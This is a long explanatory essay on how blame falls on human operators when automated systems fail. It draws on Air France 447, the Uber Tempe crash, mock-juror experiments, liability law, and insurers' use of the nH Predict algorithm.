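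Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After a long time only watching, the expert may perform like the beginner. But operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never learn how.

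Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency has to act without this preparation.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people can't watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

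People are also worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Uber crash, reviews studies showing this in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. Making a machine more reliable can therefore make its operator less likely to catch the remaining failures, much as the recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application.

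Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training also has to teach general problem-solving. She thought the operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. If a failure could develop within seconds, she wanted the response to be automatic. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

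### Four and a half minutes over the Atlantic

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. It carried 216 passengers and 12 crew, including three pilots, according to *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), a note from the BEA, France's air accident investigators.

The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The probes gave inconsistent speeds, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In alternate law, the computers no longer override commands that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

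One of the two co-pilots at the controls pulled back on his stick, and the plane climbed and stalled. Pilots learn to get out of a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept pulling back. According to Elish, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air reached 41 degrees; it should have been about 3, and a stall begins at about 10. The plane hit the ocean about four and a half minutes after the probes iced over, and everyone on board died.

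A presentation of the BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists the pilots' destabilising control inputs among the events that led to the crash. It also says that the pilots never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for handling it. According to *Flying*, an aviation magazine, the report described the crew as "completely surprised" and eventually suffering a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

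The pilots had some of the information they needed. A synthetic voice announced the stall, and the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Elish thinks they also had enough time, since the plane was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

But other information was missing or misleading. When the angle of the wings became extreme, the computers treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right action, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The two control sticks also moved independently, so neither co-pilot could feel what the other was doing. At one point, one was pushing forward while the other was pulling back. The senior pilot joined them during the emergency, but the crew didn't recover control.

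The crash fits Bainbridge's warning about later generations of operators fairly well. The co-pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor the systems more than they fly by hand. But lost skill may not be the main explanation, because the co-pilots may never have had the skill they needed. AVweb reports that they had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

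### The companies in court

The companies knew that the probes could fail, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this plane. An Associated Press investigation found that Airbus had known about problems with this type since at least 2002, according to the agency's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter but acknowledged their civil liability, according to Bir (2026). The court found that both companies had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these mistakes caused the crash. Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they then appealed against the acquittal and in November 2025 asked the appeal court to convict both companies.

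On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal found Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Airbus had underestimated the problem with the probes and failed to inform airlines' crews properly. Air France had failed to give its pilots the necessary training and information. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", and that "nothing can be held against" the pilots.

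Both courts thought the companies had made mistakes. They disagreed about whether those mistakes caused the deaths, given what the pilots did in between. The appeal court has the better argument, because a company that doesn't prepare a crew for a failure it knows could happen should expect the crew to respond badly.

The appeal court's words "solely and entirely" make more sense as a judgment about who deserved the blame than as an account of what caused the crash. The investigators' list of causes includes the pilots' inputs and the procedure they missed, and the court did not rule out that the pilots had made errors.

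Airbus and Air France each received the maximum fine of €225,000, which Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) equates to a few minutes of revenue. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son on Flight 447, told the Associated Press that he wanted the executives of the time to go to prison, but the case was against the companies, not individuals. In September 2026 a Paris court fined the airline Swiftair the same €225,000 over the 2014 Air Algérie crash, which killed 116 people (France-Guyane, *Ouagadougou-Alger*, 2026).

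Air France and Airbus said they would appeal, and Airbus said it would go to France's highest court. An appeal there would concern the law more than what happened in the cockpit. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026, so the outcome could still change.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Uber's rules required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

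The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
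| 1.5 | The system classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it needed to work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for such people.

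The system suppressed braking because Uber was worried about false alarms. If the car needed to brake hard to avoid a collision, the software waited one second to check the danger or let the operator take over. It gave no warning when this second began. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator in emergencies, but Vasquez got her first alert a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg.

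The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

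Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to fast failures like this one. Uber had turned off one such response and restricted the other, leaving a person to make up for both.

### What Vasquez and Uber did

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her last such glance began about six seconds before the crash and lasted about five. Her lawyers said she was looking at an Uber messaging app for employees while the show played, according to Fox News.

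The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez therefore had a real chance to prevent Herzberg's death, unlike the imaginary radiologist with 29 seconds per scan.

The Uber operator had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and earlier uneventful trips may have taught her that she could look away. Mackworth's half-hour limit does not explain her distraction, because the show was already streaming before the car reached a public road. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but also described one of her long glances as deliberate.

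Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A second person could have noticed a danger or reminded a distracted driver to look up.

Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the rest. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance in late 2017. The division that ran the tests had over 1,000 staff but no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

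The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Uber resumed testing nine months later, at a maximum of 25 miles per hour. It put two people in each car again, installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also stopped suppressing its own system's braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber could apparently have had better safeguards before the crash, though perhaps only by testing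 more slowly and spending more on each car.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow (2023) reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. The conviction could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation, according to KTNV.

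*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, notes that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded usefully to the alert, but Vasquez was supposed to be watching the road without waiting for one.

### Elish's argument

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone partly from Flight 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and then applied it to the Uber crash.

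At Three Mile Island, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Someone had also left valves closed after a test two days earlier, which blocked the backup supply. The control room had no direct measure of the water level, and the operators relied on an indirect reading that was wrong. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's core melted.

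The operators had made the accident worse, but the plant's designers had given them poor instruments and its managers had tolerated clogging for weeks. Newspapers still focused on "human error". A presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, yet wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish argues that automation divides control among designers, managers, regulators and operators without dividing responsibility in the same way. American aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do. Regulators can also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, only the pilot seems to have failed, because the autopilot met its standard.

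This lets people praise the machine when things go well and blame the operator when they don't. A 1986 newspaper article quoted an expert who promised that the computers on an earlier Airbus would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". When Flight 447 crashed, American headlines focused on the pilots.

Elish doesn't think operators always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses. The machine indicated to technicians that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, and the manufacturer got the blame. The accidents became widely known only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects operators to be blamed mainly after sudden, highly publicized accidents. Her argument is about how people see responsibility, especially in America, and she doesn't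 try to predict who will be legally liable.

### How well the argument holds up

One objection is that the operators did make mistakes. Elish admits this, so it doesn't refute her, but her definition requires that the operators had limited control, and the cases differ a good deal in how much they had. The operators at Three Mile Island had false information. The pilots of Flight 447 had a correct warning but lacked the training to respond well. Vasquez had a clear view, working brakes and enough time, and she knew the rule against using a phone. Her case fits the definition least well of the three, and she deserves a substantial share of the blame.

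*Unsafe at any AUC* recommends generally assuming that operators act in good faith and make the best judgments they can with the information they have. That assumption seems right for the pilots but not for Vasquez. The paper also warns that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, which applies to both crashes. Flight 447's autopilot disconnected and Uber's software suppressed braking, both as designed. Blaming Vasquez shouldn't stop anyone from asking who approved Uber's design.

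Another objection is that the technology didn't entirely escape blame. Official investigators looked beyond the operators and described faulty equipment, poor training and bad management. Elish's evidence comes largely from headlines and selected passages, and she wrote about the Uber crash before the NTSB had finished its investigation.

Still, in its final report the NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but Volvo's automatic braking probably would have too, so the investigators had some choice about which failure to emphasise. The NTSB says it does not assign blame, but a reader who sees only the probable cause could easily conclude that Vasquez was mainly to blame.

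The 2026 ruling is the best evidence against a strong version of Elish's claim, that companies reliably escape responsibility by blaming the operator. Airbus and Air France both blamed the pilots, and the appeal court rejected this. But the ruling came 17 years after the crash and took over 400 pages, and the companies are still contesting it.

The two criminal cases also don't show whether courts generally prefer to blame operators or companies. Prosecutors could charge Vasquez but not the pilots of Flight 447, who were dead. The two countries' laws differed, as did the evidence against the operators. Experiments that change only one detail of an accident are a better way to find out how people assign blame.

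The cases still support a narrower claim, that blame tends to reach the operator first and that moving it elsewhere takes a long investigation. This is more worrying for ordinary jobs than for aviation, because few mistakes at work get this much attention. If the translation agency drops its translator over the wrong dose, nobody is likely to spend 17 years investigating who was responsible for his quota.

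Elish's point about design also holds even in the Uber case. A company that makes a person the last defence against a fast failure can predict that some of the people it hires will be looking elsewhere. She notes that Google's self-driving car programme decided it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver in the hardest situations, and changed its focus.

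## Who is blamed and who pays when a person and a machine fail together

Researchers can test Elish's argument by describing an invented accident to several groups of people and changing one detail for each group.

### When a machine hands over to a person

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked 30 Americans eligible for jury service to judge 16 car crashes. In each, the car's AI had handed control to the driver before the crash. The crashes differed in how much driving the person had done recently, how bad the conditions were, and how soon the crash followed the handover. Participants marked who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI).

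The average was 12.5, and no crash averaged as high as 28. Replacing the AI on the scale with its developers or the company that built it hardly changed the result. Avery calls this tendency "fumble bias".

"Bias" may be too strong a word for some of these answers. In several of the crashes, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, so it seems reasonable to blame the driver.

Avery's second experiment is more convincing because it included a version without a machine. The 130 participants read about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man couldn't pay and went to jail, and the charges were later dropped. When the recommendation came from a human expert, participants divided the fault about equally between the expert and the judge, with an average of 47. When it came from an AI, the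 average fell to 38, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations, so the judge got more of the blame for the same decision.

Avery then told some people about research showing that handovers put the person at a disadvantage. Their average was 49, compared with 38 for people who weren't told. Avery suggests that judges could give juries similar information. But the instructions were rather leading, since they said that handovers set the person up to fail.

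People do blame a machine when it is the only one to make a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues told participants about crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When the main driver was steering correctly and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the backup, whether it was a person or a machine.

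When the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it, however, the 786 participants in the first study blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine on a 100-point scale. They gave the machine and its maker an average of 68 points of blame when machines filled both roles, 57 when the backup was human, and 53 when the main driver was human.

The machine made the same mistake each time, but the machine and its maker received 11 to 15 points less blame when a person also failed. This is good evidence for an accountability sink, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The human got about 17 points more blame than the machine in the first two studies, but under 3 points more in the largest, which had 2,000 participants.

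People also accept more responsibility when they work with an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story didn't show which member had caused it.

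In all four experiments, participants gave the human more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The difference was 7 to 14 points out of 100 (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). It appeared even when participants imagined being the human on the team. In the first experiment, they rated their own responsibility at 48 with an AI and 41 with a colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In the experiment that measured this perception, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, which would have made the results more reliable.

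A bigger problem is that participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members. A participant who thought software can't be responsible had to blame the human, even if they would rather have blamed the bank for setting up the team that way.

### When the overseer has only one option

People who are blamed may feel less responsible than outsiders think they are. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. When the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions. For some participants, an AI disabled the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. On the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one.

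People with only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. People with one action didn't hold the developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility seems to have disappeared rather than moved to someone else.

Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in under 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing wouldn't save the drone. Similarly, the agency translator is allowed to reject files but doesn't have time to find out which ones he should reject.

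Limiting people to one action was also the only restriction that significantly improved their decisions. The design that best protected the drone therefore left the person nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues worry that designers will respond by adding a useless second option, which would make the overseer feel responsible without giving them any more control.

### When a doctor disagrees with the AI

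An AI can also create evidence against the person who works with it. If it flags a scan and the radiologist finds nothing wrong, a patient's lawyer can later show that the radiologist had a warning.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which over 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. One of the two cases involved a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

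| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. It is fair to judge someone more harshly for missing a problem after a warning, but the extra blame should depend on how often the warnings are wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people tend to think AI gets everything right.

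Blame also depends on how the radiologist works with the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 follow-up with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53 percent if the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. A hospital can therefore give its radiologists some legal protection by paying for two readings, though this reduces the time that AI saves.

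Similar results appear when doctors choose a treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated an experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had described in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy and rated how reasonable the doctor's choice of dose had been, from 1 to 7. The average ratings from 1,202 Americans were:

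| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support added about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave. The pattern was less consistent among German doctors and members of the public, but when the AI's advice matched standard care, both groups thought it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it.

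These studies show that the threat of blame won't necessarily make reviewers careful, because they can reduce their risk by agreeing with the machine instead of checking more thoroughly. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then have to go through unnecessary tests. In terms of the override formula, reviewers who fear blame may correct fewer of the machine's errors and also spoil fewer of its right answers.

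### Blame higher up the organisation

Most of these experiments asked only how much to blame a person, a machine and sometimes the machine's maker. When survey respondents could also blame managers and departments, the nearest human no longer got most of the blame.

The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked over 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks by itself. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter each chose the employee using the agent, that employee's manager, and the company's risk team. About 10 percent chose the vendor, and another 10 percent were unsure.

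*AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh about Wharton's October 2026 report *The Adaptive Advantage*, says that 48 percent of managers let AI do work but require a person to approve it first. Another 35 percent use AI for suggestions or drafts and leave the decision to a person. Most of these managers therefore keep a human in the loop, but they don't agree on whether that person should answer for mistakes. Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the report, said that when he asked senior leaders who was responsible, they most often replied that they had never thought about it.

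Workers are even less inclined to blame the nearest employee. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, an American supplier of workplace safety equipment, asked 514 people in manufacturing, construction and similar jobs whom they would blame for a mistake in a safety procedure (Tilo, 2026, *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*). When an AI had drafted the procedure, nobody had reviewed it and someone was seriously injured, 56 percent blamed the company's leaders or its safety department. Only 9 percent blamed the employee who had handled the document.

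This is evidence against a simple rule that blame falls on the nearest human. But the survey also randomly varied who wrote and reviewed the procedure, and when someone had reviewed the AI's draft, the share of respondents blaming leaders or the safety department fell from 56 to 39 percent. Some of the blame presumably moved to the reviewer, so a reviewer may protect a company's leaders much as a human driver protected the carmaker in the experiments by Awad and colleagues.

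The leaders may also think that documents are being reviewed when they aren't. In the same survey, 74 percent of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, but only 23 percent of safety professionals said so.

Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026) describes an IBM survey in which 43 percent of employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other surveys, because the person people think should be responsible may not be the one who gets in trouble.

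Blame that moves up an organisation doesn't always reach someone with more control. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,001 senior IT managers at large American companies. Three in four expected IT leaders to take responsibility if an AI agent broke company rules, exposed data or harmed a customer. Yet six in ten said IT had never formally approved most of the agents their company was using. Workato, which paid for the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents, so it benefits if IT managers are worried. But if the managers' answers are accurate, a senior manager can also be an accountability sink.

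Some companies now describe AI agents as employees, which could shift blame to the software. In an experiment summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, managers reviewed documents supposedly produced by an AI tool, an AI team member called Alex-3 or a person. The label made little difference overall, but among managers whose companies already had "AI employees", those who thought the documents came from Alex-3 checked them 16 percent less intensively than those who thought they came from a tool. They also considered themselves less accountable and the AI more so. This result comes from only part of the sample, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, calling AI agents employees is a bad idea, because software has no job, licence or money to lose.

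### Who pays the damages

Being blamed for an accident is different from paying for it. Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes while doing their job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule is common, though its details vary between countries.

Suppose the agency translator is an employee, and a patient takes the wrong dose because of the leaflet he approved. If a court finds that he was careless and awards the patient $1 million, she can collect it from the agency or its insurer. The translator may be liable too, but if he has $20,000 in savings, that is only 2 percent of the award, so the agency could shift little of it to him. If the agency said he was careless, it would help the patient's case, because that is one of the things she has to prove.

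The agency would be more likely to avoid paying damages if the translator were an independent contractor, because vicarious liability usually doesn't cover contractors. The patient could still argue that the agency itself was negligent in asking one person to approve 90,000 words in a shift.

Tim Sanders of G2, a software marketplace, similarly expects companies to be liable for most AI failures. He said in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) that he didn't expect one employee to be held liable for a mistake unless the employee was grossly negligent. Sanders isn't a lawyer, but vicarious liability supports his view.

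Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot for giving a passenger wrong advice. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to apply before travelling. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard, 2026) reports that the airline argued the chatbot was a separate entity and denied liability for what it said. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the argument is weak anywhere, since a company chooses to put a chatbot on its website and can take it down.

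*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much the division of blame can differ from the division of payment. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot system on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

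In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla had said it would appeal.

The jurors assigned McGee twice as much responsibility as Tesla, which fits the experiments, but they still made Tesla liable for $243 million. They held Tesla responsible for its own conduct, and over 80 percent of the total was punitive damages. Vicarious liability didn't apply because McGee wasn't Tesla's employee.

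This suggests how a company could benefit from an accountability sink even when it has to pay compensation. If a careless employee gets all the blame, the company is less likely to face punitive damages or have to change how it works. It can also tell customers that it has dealt with the problem. Those benefits could easily be worth more to the company than anything the employee could pay toward the damages.

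### What individuals can still lose

Vicarious liability makes the employer pay damages, but it doesn't protect the employee from losing a job or licence, or from getting a criminal record. After the crash in Tempe, for example, Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, and Rafaela Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

Dismissal is probably the most common risk, since an employer doesn't need a court to impose it. Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer, told Canadian HR Reporter that discipline is appropriate if an employee copies an AI's invented facts into client work without checking them. She would treat an employee differently if they followed the employer's policies, used their judgment and checked the work, but still missed a mistake. Managers can lose their jobs too, and nearly a quarter of the IT managers in the survey reported by Estado de Minas thought people would expect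 them to resign or step aside after a serious public incident.

Members of regulated professions also answer to the bodies that license them. Legal responsibility for harm involving AI is unsettled for doctors. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41 percent expected radiologists to take this responsibility, while 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

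Responsibility is clearer for lawyers, because courts have punished many of them for citing cases that an AI invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had kept defending the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

Later courts have disagreed about whether to punish the lawyers or their firms. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed official in California ordered two firms to pay about $31,000 but didn't penalise the individual lawyers, who had admitted their mistakes. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), only one of three lawyers had used ChatGPT, but a judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction their firm.

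### The case for holding the signer responsible

There is a good case for the Alabama decision to punish the two lawyers who hadn't used ChatGPT, though it may seem harsh. If a lawyer could escape punishment by saying that a colleague or a program had supplied the citations, a signature on a brief would give the court little assurance that its citations had been checked.

People also tend to be more careful when they expect to answer for their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes research in which making people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced automation bias. In the mock trials, by contrast, jurors judged a doctor partly by whether the doctor had agreed with the AI. Employers who want careful reviewers should therefore reward them for being right, including when they overrule the machine.

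A named person can also give victims someone who has to answer them. Herbert Post, a vice president at TRADESAFE, told Tilo that unless someone signs a safety procedure and answers for it, "the AI got it wrong" becomes the default explanation. Customers who face one of Davies's accountability sinks have this problem, because they can't reach anyone responsible for the decision.

Personal responsibility can give employees some power. A lawyer who could lose their licence has a strong reason to refuse to sign a brief they haven't read. The firm can't easily give the brief to another lawyer, because that lawyer would face the same risk. The agency translator has no licence to protect, and the agency could probably find someone else to approve the files if the translator refused.

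Davies's principle, that people can be accountable for a decision only as far as they can change it, helps to separate these cases. Lawyers who sign a brief can look up a citation in minutes and remove it if the case doesn't exist. They are clearly accountable under this principle, and punishing them should make other lawyers check their citations. The agency translator is not accountable under it for any file he had no time to read.

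Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, makes a similar distinction in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)*. She argues that accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". An executive who approves an AI agent's role is responsible for that design, while an employee who reviews one of its decisions is responsible only for what they can really decide. In the same article, Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the software company Make, says that nobody should run an AI workflow without a named owner. That is a good rule if the owner can change or stop the workflow, but otherwise the company has only chosen in advance whom to blame.

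The translator still deserves some blame if he approved all 90,000 words without opening a file, because he could at least have checked the doses in the drug leaflets. If he checked those first and told the agency that he hadn't read the rest, the agency should be responsible for sending the rest to clients.

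## Health insurance reviewers and the nH Predict algorithm

When an American insurer refuses to pay for care because it isn't medically necessary, a doctor usually has to make that decision. The doctor's signature shows whom to blame, and also that a doctor made the decision.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. By 2023 over 31 million of them had a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private company runs with public money. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of recovery in a nursing home for patients who have spent three days in hospital. A Medicare Advantage insurer can stop paying much sooner if it decides the patient no longer needs daily skilled care.

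### A forecast of 16.6 days

Many insurers hired naviHealth to manage these stays. In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) described how naviHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, to forecast how long each patient would need to stay. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, entered the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, living situation and abilities, such as how much help they needed to use the toilet. The program compared the patient with similar people in a database of six million past patients. Within minutes, it estimated the length of stay and gave a discharge date.

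The case manager then followed the patient's progress and gathered the medical records. If the case manager didn't think more days were justified, the file went to a naviHealth physician, called a medical director, who decided whether to end payment.

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin who lived alone, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer, Security Health Plan, denied further coverage, a medical director cited that figure in concluding that she had recovered enough to leave. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to medical notes from that month, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she couldn't dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help.

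Walter spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, to continue her treatment. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars for over three weeks of care.

The forecast probably strongly influenced the decision, because the patient's notes so clearly contradicted it. But the citation doesn't prove that the forecast decided the case, since a doctor who had studied the notes could also have cited it. NaviHealth told STAT that it based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and used nH Predict only as a guide to the care a patient might need.

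Former employees objected to how managers applied the program after UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Most didn't blame the program itself. Several found it helpful for understanding patients' needs, and one liked that it was meant to get people home sooner, where they are less likely to catch infections.

### A target for agreement

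In 2022, according to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth wanted case managers to keep stays within 3 percent of the forecast. In 2023 the target was less than 1 percent. It applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay no more than 101 days in total.

Suppose that a case manager keeps some patients for d extra days and everyone else leaves on the forecast date. If the average forecast is L days and the target is t, the share of patients who can stay longer is at most:

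tL/d

If the forecast is 17 days and an extension lasts a week, at most about 7 percent of patients could get the extension under the 3 percent target, and 2.4 percent under the 1 percent target. These limits stay the same no matter how many patients need the extra week.

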